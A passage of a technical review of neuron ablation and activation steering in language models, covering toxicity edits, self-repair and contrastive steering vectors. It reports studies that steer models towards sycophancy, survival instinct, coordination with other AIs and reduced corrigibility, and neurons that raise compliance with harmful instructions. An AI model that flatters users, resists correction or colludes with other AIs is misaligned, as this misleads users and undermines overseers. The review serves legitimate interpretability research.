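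Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that lowered the reading into four groups, according to the direction of the write vector and the sign of the activation before DPO:

| Write vector points | Activation | Effect of zeroing on toxicity | Shift during DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Lowers it | Down, towards zero |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Raises it | Down, away from zero |
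| Away from toxicity | Positive | Raises it | Up, away from zero |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Lowers it | Up, towards zero |

The original explanation concerned only the strongest members of the first group. Zeroing could also help in the last group, where a negative activation reverses an "anti-toxic" write vector and so adds toxicity. In the two middle groups, zeroing is counterproductive because increasing the activation's magnitude reduces toxicity.

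The middle groups mattered more in Llama than in GPT-2 medium. In GPT-2 medium, patching only the first and last groups reduced toxicity to 0.216, almost as low as with DPO. In Llama, patching the same two groups reduced it only to 0.465, and adding the middle groups lowered it to 0.278. The order of adding the groups might affect this split. Still, much of the achievable reduction in Llama appeared only once the patch included shifts that zeroing cannot produce.

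Patching all four groups gave lower toxicity than DPO in GPT-2 medium and Mistral, and came close to DPO in the other two models. Patching can beat DPO because the groups contain only neurons that DPO moved in a helpful direction, so it leaves out DPO's unhelpful changes. When Yang and colleagues instead patched the neurons that had moved in the unhelpful direction, GPT-2's toxicity rose to 0.853.

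The selection also guarantees the pattern of shifts in the table. If Δᵢ is positive, a neuron that writes towards toxicity must have become less active, and one that writes away from it must have become more active. Over all neurons, the correlation between a neuron's shift and its alignment with the probe was at most 0.004, and Yang and colleagues describe the shifts as largely random. The evidence for four coordinated groups is therefore weak. The results fit better with a slight surplus of helpful shifts among many unhelpful and irrelevant ones. The patching results still show that many small changes can add up to a large effect on the output.

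A shift along one direction is also roughly what we would expect from the training objective. *MetaSteer* (2026) starts from a single choice between a preferred token and a rejected one. The difference between their log-probabilities is h · (e₊ − e₋), where h is the final hidden state and e₊ and e₋ are the two tokens' vectors in the output matrix. The simplest way to increase this difference is to move h along e₊ − e₋. This analysis is exact only at the first token where two answers differ, so treating all of DPO as a shift along one shared direction is an approximation.

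Yang and colleagues then used this idea to design an edit that needs no DPO-trained model. They sort all neurons into the four types and select a fraction β of each. They multiply a selected neuron's activation by 1 − α if the neuron currently adds toxicity and by 1 + α if it currently reduces toxicity. For most models, they prefer to change the activations of 55% of neurons by 1% each.

Such small changes can matter because they all lower the toxicity reading. Let cᵢ = mᵢ(vᵢ · û) be the amount that neuron i adds to the reading. In the unmodified model, positive and negative contributions partly cancel. The edit changes every selected contribution by −α|cᵢ|, so the changes don't cancel and their total is −αΣ|cᵢ|. If we ignore how changes in one layer affect the next, lowering the contributions of 55% of Llama's neurons (about 252,000) by 1% of their size reduces the reading as much as zeroing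 about 2,500 neurons that all add toxicity and have contributions of average size.

The write vectors also have components unrelated to toxicity, which point in many different directions and should partly cancel when the edit covers enough neurons. The combined change to the hidden state then lies closer to the toxicity direction than the change from any one neuron. Although the method edits individual neurons, its effect on the hidden state resembles steering spread over all the layers.

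| Model | Toxicity after DPO | Toxicity with small shifts | F1, unmodified | F1 after DPO | F1 with small shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.193 | 0.195 | 0.183 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.196 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.245 | 0.216 | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.210 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.191 | 0.125 | 0.221 | 0.223 | 0.202 |

Yang and colleagues say the method outperforms DPO. It reduces toxicity more than DPO in three models and ties with it in Llama. Unlike DPO, it also keeps perplexity close to that of the unmodified models. But it lowers F1 by between 5% and 13%, which they call a slight decrease, while DPO leaves F1 within 2% of its original value. Editing more neurons lowers both toxicity and F1 further. With 80% of neurons edited, Llama's toxicity falls to 0.045 and its F1 to 0.186.

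In GPT-2 medium, the small shifts reduced toxicity more than subtracting the probe direction did at a similar F1. When Yang and colleagues increased the steering strength until F1 fell to 0.180, toxicity was 0.250 and perplexity was about 28. The small shifts gave a toxicity of 0.203 and an F1 of 0.183, with no increase in perplexity. They also did better on all three measures in Llama. However, the steering used one layer and a direction taken from a classifier, and other choices of layer or direction might narrow the gap.

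### What the toxicity scores measure

The edit also works when the toxicity direction doesn't come from a probe. Yang and colleagues computed a direction by taking the average embedding of five swear words and subtracting the average embedding of "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". With 60% of neurons edited, toxicity fell to 0.238 in GPT-2 medium, 0.258 in Llama, 0.216 in Gemma and 0.162 in Mistral, roughly what DPO achieved. If ten words are enough to define the direction, much of the toxicity these experiments reduce may just be swearing.

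According to a warning in Detoxify's documentation, cited in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), the scorer treats profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". An edit that makes a model insult people politely could therefore score well. One of Lee and colleagues' prompts was "You are such a piece of". The original model most often continued it with a swear word, while the steered and DPO-trained versions most often continued it with "work", which can still be an insult.

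The definition of toxicity is also partly circular. According to the model card for Unitary's *toxic bert*, the original Detoxify model was trained on the Toxic Comment Classification Challenge, the same Jigsaw dataset that supplied the probe's examples. A direction learned from those labels has an advantage when a classifier trained on them scores the output. Lee and colleagues also used their probe to generate the toxic half of the DPO training pairs, so DPO trained the model to avoid text that the probe classifies as toxic. DPO's effect may therefore look more like a shift along the probe's direction than it would if people had written the pairs.

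Another problem with Perspective is that Jigsaw retrained it without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues describe an earlier study that used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, the source of the 1,199 test prompts. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will remain active only until 31 December 2026. After that, nobody will be able to check the 2024 scores by rerunning the tool.

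The edits to GPT-2 medium rank in the same order under both toxicity scorers, Perspective and Detoxify. Patching toxic neurons reproduced about 20% of DPO's effect under Perspective and 24% under Detoxify, though the Detoxify test patched twice as many neurons. Subtracting the probe direction reproduced 85% and 70%, respectively. This agreement is reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation because both scorers are based on Jigsaw's concept of toxicity.

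Toxicity may not be a single direction. Yang and colleagues extracted three directions from the write vectors of GPT-2's toxic neurons, corresponding roughly to strong swear words, milder insults and sexual terms. About 75% of all write vectors pointed towards toxicity along at least one of these directions and away from it along another. Whether a neuron counts as toxic therefore often depends on the kind of toxicity, which a single probe cannot show.

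All four models are small by current standards, and toxicity is unusually closely tied to particular words. Ablation can affect other behaviours much more, as Eswar and colleagues found for refusal, although they zeroed a far larger share of the network. The toxicity studies also ranked neurons individually to select which to ablate, and a set chosen jointly might work better.

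## Why removing a few neurons can leave a behaviour in place

In GPT-2 medium, zeroing the neurons most aligned with toxicity reduced toxicity only a fifth as much as safety training did, even though many of those neurons do promote toxic words. Several mechanisms can produce a result like this. The behaviour may be the sum of thousands of small contributions, the neurons may also serve other purposes, later layers may make up for the loss, or the neurons may reflect the behaviour without causing it. Most of these mechanisms also make edits to directions less effective, so they aren't all reasons to prefer steering.

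### Many small contributions

Suppose a model writes insults when its hidden state has a high projection on some direction, and that on one prompt the projection is 10, summed over contributions from 5,000 neurons. The top 100 neurons contribute 0.02 each, for a total of 2, and the other 4,900 contribute about 0.0016 each, for a total of 8. Zeroing the top 100 therefore lowers the projection only to 8. Lowering it to 5 would require zeroing about 1,840 more neurons, all of which also affect the hidden state in ways unrelated to insults. Subtracting 5 times the unit vector in that direction from the hidden state would lower the projection from 10 to 5 in one step.

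The output may change even less than the projection does. If a model has only two candidates for the next word, one insulting and one polite, the projection could be the insulting word's lead in the final scores. An ablation that cuts this lead by a fifth, from 10 to 8, lowers the insult's probability only from 99.995% to 99.97%, so the behaviour looks unchanged. The same proportional cut to a lead of 1 would lower the probability from 73% to 69%. An ablation can therefore seem to do nothing until it covers many neurons.

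Sparse selection methods can make this problem worse. If five neurons rise and fall together and each contributes 0.4, a classifier needs only one of them to read the signal. Zeroing that one removes 0.4 and leaves 1.6. Cavus and colleagues tested how arbitrary the choice of hallucination neurons is in Gemma 3 4B. They repeated the selection on resampled versions of the same training data and measured the overlap between the resulting lists, meaning the number of neurons two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. The overlap averaged between 0.45 and 0.69, depending on the question set. When they replaced the L1 penalty with an L2 penalty, which spreads weight across correlated neurons, only three of the original 22 neurons were still near the top.

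A second ablation tested MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the model. Zeroing seven selected neurons lowered its accuracy on biomedical questions from 48.6% to 47.7%. Zeroing random neurons from the same layers instead raised accuracy to 50.4%, a larger change. These results give little reason to think the selected neurons contribute much to the model's accuracy on these questions.

Not every behaviour is spread across so many neurons. A small set can account for a model's choice between singular and plural verbs. When a behaviour is spread out, a directional edit has the advantage of changing the total, whichever neurons produced it. But an edit at one layer directly changes only what the model has written up to that layer. If 4 of the 10 units in the example came from neurons in the second half of the model, removing the direction halfway through could leave those 4 in place, unless those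 neurons were responding to what the edit removed.

### Features that share neurons

A model can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern across several neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this arrangement, called superposition, in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training very small networks to store more features than the networks had dimensions. When each feature appeared rarely, the networks stored the features in overlapping directions, with some interference between them.

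Two neurons and three features are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose text about cats produces the activations (1, 0), text about cars produces (0, 1), and insults produce (0.7, 0.7). The model can tell the three apart as long as they rarely occur together. A text about both cats and cars would produce (1, 1), which looks like a strong insult. Now suppose we want to remove insults, either by zeroing the first neuron or by removing the direction (0.71, 0.71):

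| Feature | Intact | First neuron zeroed | Insult direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Cars | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Insults | (0.7, 0.7) | (0, 0.7) | (0, 0) |

Zeroing the neuron deletes the cats feature but only weakens the insults feature, which the model could now process as cars. Zeroing both neurons would delete all three features. Removing the insults direction deletes insults and leaves the other two features distinguishable, but it shortens their vectors and forces them onto a single line. Superposition therefore limits directional edits too. The damage is usually smaller in a real hidden state, because thousands of dimensions leave room for feature directions that are nearly perpendicular.

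One way to work with shared neurons is to edit a neuron only when its activation is in the range typical of the target. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) do this with NeuronLens, described in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. They record a neuron's activations on examples of one category, compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ, and zero the neuron only when its activation is between μ − 2.5σ and μ + 2.5σ. If a neuron averages 3 on sports stories with a standard deviation of 0.4, the range is 2 to 4, so they would zero an activation of 3.1 and leave one of 0.5 unchanged.

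Their units are coordinates of the hidden state and not neurons inside the MLP. They also edit 30% to 50% of the coordinates in the next-to-last layer, which is far from a few. The test was to make a model fail to recognise one category of text while still recognising the others. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each edit cost:

| Model and texts | Target, full zeroing | Others, full zeroing | Target, range only | Others, range only |
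|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 15.5 | 84.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia | 81.0 | 15.4 | 78.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, news | 93.4 | 66.0 | 93.5 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, emotions | 79.5 | 69.6 | 79.7 | 59.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, encyclopedia | 99.2 | 91.2 | 98.6 | 66.3 |

Restricting the edit to a range preserved much more of the other categories and barely weakened the main effect. It also did less harm to Llama's general ability to predict text. With the news categories, full zeroing raised perplexity from 7.0 to 12.8, and the range edit raised it to 8.0.

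Llama still lost about half or more of its accuracy on the categories that the edit should have left alone. In Haider and colleagues' measurements of Llama on the emotion texts, the activation ranges of two categories overlapped by more than half in 76% of pairwise comparisons, although they describe the overlap as limited. With that much overlap, a range wide enough to include nearly every activation for one category will also include many of the activations for the others.

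They also compared NeuronLens with directional edits on Llama and the news categories. They computed a difference-in-means vector at layer 14 for each of the four categories and either subtracted a fixed multiple of it or removed the direction entirely. For this comparison they narrowed the ranges to one standard deviation on each side and applied them to every coordinate. Averaged over the four categories, the results were:

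| Edit | Points lost on target | Points lost on others | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero coordinates within range | 93 | 30 | 0.6 |
| Subtract vector (average over tokens) | 75 | 14 | 1.1 |
| Subtract vector (last token only) | 98 | 24 | 4.1 |
| Subtract last-token vector within range | 98 | 26 | 1.3 |
| Directional ablation | 100 | 97 | 994 |

Directional ablation destroyed the model's ability to recognise any of the categories or to write. Subtracting a fixed amount worked much better. The vector averaged over tokens affected the other categories less than the range edit did. Its average effect on the target was also smaller, but this was because of one category that it hardly changed.

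The collapse may have happened because directional ablation removes the whole projection, including any part that all texts share. If every hidden state has a projection between 50 and 55 on the direction, and only the last 5 units carry the topic, ablation also removes 50 units that the model may need. Haider and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their result shows that using a direction doesn't guarantee precision, but it comes from one model and one layer, so it doesn't show that directional ablation generally fails.

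### Repairs by later layers

Removing part of a model also changes the input to later parts, which may then compensate for the loss. Researchers first noticed this in a narrow task, predicting which of two names should complete a sentence. McGrath and colleagues (2023) then ablated whole layers on a dataset of facts and found that other layers compensated. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads to replace a severed one.

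Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated smaller parts of the model and used ordinary text. They ablated individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention block, by replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. For Pythia 1B, they did this on a million tokens from the model's training data.

A head's direct effect is the amount that its output adds to the final score of the correct next token, without passing through any later component. If nothing else responded to the ablation, the score would change by exactly the change in this direct effect. They therefore define:

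self-repair = (change in the token's score) − (change in the head's direct effect)

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score. Ablating it should lower the score by 0.5, but the score falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has made up for 60% of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families and sizes, mainly for heads in later layers. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much from token to token that the average is a poor guide to any one prediction. On some tokens self-repair overshot, and the model did better without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, they found no clear relation between the size of the effect and what happened after ablation. A small change after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that the component was unimportant.

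Part of the repair requires no response from any later attention head or neuron. Before the final scoring step, the model divides the hidden state by a scaling factor S that is proportional to its length. Ablating a head tends to shorten the hidden state, so the factor falls to a smaller value S′, and everything that remains counts for more:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

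If the original score is 15 and S/S′ is 1.02, the first term adds 0.3. The second term is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21, and the 2% change in scaling has offset more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this step. They chose one head in Pythia 160M as a clear example and examined the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The scaling factor fell on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with a resampled one, 99% when they used the mean and 100% when they used zero.

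Some of the remaining recovery comes from MLP neurons that normally cancel part of what earlier components have written. When an ablation removes that earlier output, these neurons cancel less, and the score rises again. Only a few neurons account for this on any one prompt, but they differ between prompts, so ablating a fixed list of "repair neurons" as well would not solve the problem.

The evidence above comes from ablating heads or whole layers, and there is much less evidence that models repair the loss of individual neurons. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can lose several important units with little effect before suddenly collapsing, and suggests that the remaining units partly compensate. But the study did not measure whether the remaining units changed their activity. If they already carried the same information, the model would survive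 the loss without any change in them. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to record the later units before and after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda's formula would work for this because it applies to any component that adds to the hidden state, including a single neuron.

Self-repair can weaken directional edits for the same reason. Later layers take the edited hidden state as input and may write some of the removed property back or stop cancelling it. If the edit shortens the hidden state, the rescaling step will also amplify what is left.

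### Neurons that predict a behaviour without controlling it

The hallucination neurons that Gao and colleagues found predict hallucinations well. The team used trivia questions to find them, but a classifier built on these neurons also worked on biomedical questions and, in most models, on questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine. On questions about invented things, it correctly classified 96.7% of Llama 3.3 70B's answers, compared with 69.6% for a classifier built on random neurons. For Llama 3.1 8B, it did worse than the random-neuron classifier, at 43.1% against 50.6%. The neurons also predicted hallucinations in the base models, which hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions, so they seem to come from pretraining.

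Changing the neurons' activations had a modest effect, mostly on what Gao and colleagues call over-compliance rather than on factual errors. Scaling the neurons up generally made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, give in when a user disputed a correct answer, and comply with harmful instructions. Compliance rose with the scaling factor at an average slope of about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these slopes are percentage points per unit of the scaling factor, switching the neurons off entirely would lower compliance by only two or three points on average. Gao and colleagues write that simple suppression or amplification is not enough for effective control.

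In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether such neurons can be used to reduce factual errors. They gave four medical question datasets to three medical models and to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and collected about 21,000 answers from each model. They then trained a probe on the neurons of one layer to predict whether each answer would be wrong. The probe gave a random wrong answer a higher score than a random correct one 77% to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

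Selected neurons worked better than random ones in probes that used fewer than about 50, but the difference had disappeared by about 300. The most predictive neurons also changed with position in the text. The top 50 at different token positions overlapped by at most 0.03 on the 0-to-1 measure that Cavus and colleagues used, although the overall pattern of activity stayed similar. An ablation that zeroes the same neurons at every token could therefore miss much of the signal.

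Part of this predictive success may come from recognising the type of question. The main scores pool all four datasets, and the models find some much harder than others. Meditron, one of the medical models, was wrong on about 5% of one dataset and 74% of another, so a probe could do well just by telling the datasets apart. Scores within the two sets of medical exam questions, MedMCQA and MedQA, are lower for the medical models:

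| Model | All datasets | All datasets, 500 random neurons | MedMCQA only | MedQA only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.722 | 0.661 |
| Meditron 7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.612 | 0.582 |
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.859 | 0.785 |

A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The probe could barely predict errors on exam questions for Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, so the neurons it identified would be expected to give little control there. Llama is the better test of whether a signal that a probe can read can also be used to control behaviour.

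Vankadaru and colleagues then changed the activations of the most strongly contributing neurons on questions they had held back. This shifted the model's output by 0.012, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, a difference that was not statistically significant. Stronger changes did not affect accuracy. Across the 16 combinations of model and dataset, targeted edits never differed significantly from the controls. Some of these tests had fewer than 50 wrong answers, too few to detect much, but the larger tests showed no advantage either. The team edited only the layer where the probe worked best, so editing several layers together might still succeed.

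The researchers also steered along two directions: the difference in means between wrong and correct answers, and the direction in which activations varied most. Neither gave reliable control, so the failure is not limited to neurons. Similarly, in the earlier experiment, a direction separated open losses from settled ones but did not steer the model's wagers.

The two hallucination studies are compatible because they measured different outcomes. A model that accepts a false premise may be able to reject it, so making the model less compliant could be enough. But a model that gives the wrong answer on a medical exam may never have learned the right one, and switching off neurons will not supply it. Reducing hallucination on such questions might mean getting the model to answer "I don't know", which would not raise its score on a test that counts correct answers.

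Results on emotion are similarly mixed. In *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) used synthetic dialogues to find neurons that were consistently active for each of six basic emotions, then removed them and tested whether the model could still identify the emotion. Accuracy fell sharply for some emotions but stayed about the same or improved for others. Lee and colleagues suspect that neurons overlap and complement each other. Some neurons may also be active during an emotion without helping to identify it.

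Other work has had more success. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, report causal evidence for such neurons in three models that process speech. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* (2025) reports that adjusting whole emotion circuits, groups of components that work together, made a model express the intended emotion 99.65% of the time, more often than prompting or steering did. That study tested expressing emotions rather than recognising them, and it adjusted circuits rather than deleting neurons. Its result still suggests that the failure of a simple ablation does not rule out control through a better-chosen set of components.

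### Units that the whole model depends on

Removing a few units can also have a very large effect without giving any useful control. Qin and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units whose removal would severely damage a model. They added random noise to the model's input 100 times and ranked units by how much their activations changed. They then zeroed units in order, starting with those that changed most, until perplexity rose at least tenfold.

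In 21 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, this took between 3 and 45 units:

| Model | Units zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3.9 million |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

After the edit, three of the largest models, including the 70B and 72B models in the table, scored zero on all seven benchmarks, which covered knowledge, science, coding, maths and following instructions. Each model's list of critical units stayed the same when Qin and colleagues changed the input text or its language, and also after further training.

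These units are probably not neurons in the sense used here, because Qin and colleagues count more than 1.1 billion of them in the 72B model, which has only about 2.4 million MLP neurons. Most of the critical units belong to the matrix that converts neuron activations into the MLP's output. Earlier work found that removing certain single weights from these matrices, called "super weights", can ruin a model. The critical units may be related to these super weights or to the few hidden-state coordinates that take extreme values.

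Qin and colleagues zeroed a list of units cumulatively, adding one at a time in a fixed order. Perplexity stayed nearly normal for the first units and then rose abruptly, and they stopped soon afterwards. They interpret this as a tightly linked group that fails only when all its members are gone. But the same curve would appear if zeroing the last unit alone did nearly all the damage and the earlier ones were irrelevant.

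Common ways of ranking importance missed these units. In three 70B-class models, Qin and colleagues zeroed up to 1,000 units ranked by activation size or by gradient, and perplexity rose far less than when they zeroed the few units they had identified themselves. The number of units an edit removes is therefore a poor guide to its effect, since removing a thousand apparently important units can change a model less than removing three others.

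Zeroing the critical units would eliminate toxicity, hallucination and every other behaviour, because the model could no longer produce meaningful text. Editing a direction can do similar damage if it overlaps with something the whole model relies on, which may be why perplexity rose by about a thousand when Haider and colleagues removed a direction from Llama.

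## Adding a direction to the hidden state

Activation addition is the simplest form of activation steering. It keeps the hidden state that the model has computed and adds a fixed vector to it:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes the model towards a behaviour, and a negative α pushes it away. Lee and colleagues, for example, subtracted a toxicity direction in GPT-2 medium. They took that direction from a trained probe, but most researchers use the difference between two average hidden states, which requires no training.

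### From contrast pairs to a steering vector

Suppose we want a model to agree with its users more often. We write contrast pairs in which the same question gets an agreeing and a disagreeing answer. We run the model on every text, record the hidden state at one layer and one token position, and average the differences:

v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

If the hidden state had two numbers and two pairs gave differences of (2, 0) and (2, 2), the steering vector would be their average, (2, 1). With α = 2, a hidden state of (4, 1) would become (4, 1) + 2 × (2, 1) = (8, 3). Because the two texts in a pair share a topic, subtracting one text's hidden state from the other's removes most of the topic's contribution.

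The average difference is useful only if the pairs roughly agree. Differences of (2, 0) and (0, 2) average to (1, 1), which matches neither. *TopoSteer* (2026) describes the difference in means as standard practice but doesn't claim that it is always the best choice. If the two sets of hidden states form bell-shaped clouds with the same covariance Σ, the direction that best separates them is Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), which gives less weight to directions along which the states vary a lot within each set. But the direction that best separates the sets may not be the best one for changing behaviour, and *TopoSteer* cites earlier evidence that differences in means steer better than directions from probes.

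The remaining choices are the layer, the token positions and the strength. Early layers may not yet have computed the concept, while an edit in a late layer leaves few layers to act on it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) therefore steers at a layer halfway through the network. Steering traditionally used a single layer, according to *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), but newer work has also succeeded with several layers or all of them. The token positions where researchers add the vector can differ from those where they read it.

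The size of the edit depends on both the strength α and the length of v. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) rescales each vector to length 1, so that α is the distance the hidden state moves. Even then, the same α can be a large edit in one layer and a small one in another, because hidden states tend to grow longer as they pass through the network. A move of 10 units is half the length of a hidden state of length 20, but only a tenth the length of one of length 100. Researchers usually try a range of strengths and keep one that changes the behaviour without ruining the text.

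### From whole sentences to a pair of words

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether one added vector could make the smallest GPT-2 write a particular sentence. For each target sentence, they started from a random vector z and used gradient descent to maximise the sentence's probability, leaving the model's weights alone:

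ẑ = argmax Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₍₍earlier tokens₎₎, z)

They did this for sentences from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia. BLEU, which here measures how closely the output matches the target, depended heavily on where they added the vector:

| Where they added the vector | Every token | First token only |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding, before the first layer | 34.0 | – |
| Layer 6, after attention | 100.0 | 99.8 |
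| Layer 7, after the MLP | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| All layers | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| Just before the final scoring step | 6.7 | – |

A single edit at the first token could determine a whole sentence. But each vector had up to 768 adjustable numbers and was fitted to only one sentence, so this result doesn't show that the model has reusable directions.

Their sentiment experiment came closer to showing that. They separately averaged the vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative review sentences, took the difference, and added it to the vectors of new sentences. At strengths of 0.5 and 1, "the taste is excellent!" was unchanged. At 1.5 the model produced a repetitive string about bitterness, and at 2 it wrote "the taste is unpleasant." The method did about as well as some models built for the task, but worse than methods that used much more training data. It also required a new round of gradient descent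 for every sentence.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, computed a steering vector without optimisation. They ran GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on the prompts "Love" and "Hate" and subtracted the hidden states for "Hate" from those for "Love". They multiplied the difference by a chosen coefficient and added the result to the hidden states of a new prompt. Without steering, the model continued "I hate you because" with an insult. With the vector added, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

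Their best measured result came from a vector for weddings. When it was added at layer 6 of 48, where it worked best, the model wrote about weddings in more than 90% of its continuations, compared with about 2% without steering. The vector also worked at the first layer, but its effect gradually faded after layer 6. It improved the model's predictions of sentences about weddings while preserving its predictions of unrelated ones.

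Weddings seem to have been an easy topic to steer towards. When Turner and colleagues tried single-word vectors for a range of topics on a generic prompt, relevance to the topic rose by only 5% to 20%, except for "art". Reducing toxicity was also harder. In OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, the average Perspective toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but a measure of disfluency rose from 8.9 to 13.8. In Llama 3 8B, toxicity fell only from 0.114 to 0.108, with little loss of fluency.

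### Averaging over hundreds of pairs

"Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment, so a vector from one pair contains a lot of noise. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) instead averaged the difference in hidden states over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same two-option question, but one ends with the answer "A" and the other with "B", and one of these answers shows the target behaviour. They read the hidden states at the answer letter, and later added the averaged difference at every position after the user's prompt.

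They tested seven behaviours, including corrigibility (accepting changes to oneself), myopic reward (preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The table shows the effects of subtracting and adding each vector once. The multiple-choice scores are the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the answer matching the behaviour. The scores for written answers are GPT-4's ratings of Llama 2 7B Chat's responses, where higher means more of the behaviour.

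| Behaviour | Choice: subtracted | Choice: unsteered | Choice: added | Written: subtracted | Written: unsteered | Written: added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Myopic reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
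| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

Adding most of the vectors strengthened the target behaviour, and subtracting them weakened it. In the multiple-choice test, however, both adding and subtracting the sycophancy vector slightly lowered sycophancy. In written answers, sycophancy changed as intended. At twice this strength, the 7B model told a user that eating only dessert was a great idea. Refusal changed in the multiple-choice test but hardly at all in written answers. The two tests used different models, so the question format may not be the only reason for these differences.

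Panickssery and colleagues also measured side effects on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They cut each question down to two options, and the unsteered 13B model gave the correct one an average probability of 0.63. With steering, the average ranged from 0.57 to 0.65, which they do not consider a significant effect. But guessing would score 0.5, so a fall to 0.57 removes nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing. Subtracting the hallucination vector caused that fall, although one might have hoped it would improve accuracy.

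Steering worked best at layer 13 of 32 in the 7B model and usually at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the 13B model. A vector taken from layer 13 of the 7B model also worked at other layers, even better at some earlier ones, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that the model may already have used the relevant information by then, so that changing it no longer matters.

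A vector built from multiple-choice questions may encode the answer's letter instead of its meaning. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used questions about social norms in which A always meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected", and built vectors from the hidden state just before the answer. They then kept each vector fixed and changed which letter stood for which label.

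With the original labels, steering increased the intended answer's lead by 4.63 on a log-likelihood scale, averaged over four models and after subtracting the effect of random vectors. When the labels were changed so that A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal", the previously correct letter still gained 3.00, while the intended meaning lost 0.33, so the vectors had mostly been promoting letters. On a second set of social judgements, steering followed the meaning more than the letter. The problem appeared mainly in later layers than the ones Panickssery and colleagues found best, so it may not affect their results much, but it is still a good reason to test steering on written answers.

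### Vectors that set a task

Language models can infer a task from examples in the prompt. A model given "hot: cold, big: small, dark:" will usually write "light". In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether they could extract the task as a vector and use it without the examples. They averaged the last-token hidden states from many antonym prompts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, then added the average to the hidden state at layer 12 while the model read a single new word. The model gave the correct antonym 24.3% of the time.

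They got a better vector by finding the attention heads that carry the task. They shuffled the answers in the example prompts, so that the examples no longer showed what to do. They then replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer recovered. After repeating this for every head and many tasks, they kept the ten heads in GPT-J with the largest average effect. The function vector for a task t is the sum of these heads' average outputs on prompts for that task:

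vₜ = Σ āⱼ, summed over the selected heads j

This method selects components by their measured effect on the model's output, as the better neuron scores do. It then adds their usual contribution to the hidden state instead of switching them off.

| Model | No examples | Average hidden state added | Function vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
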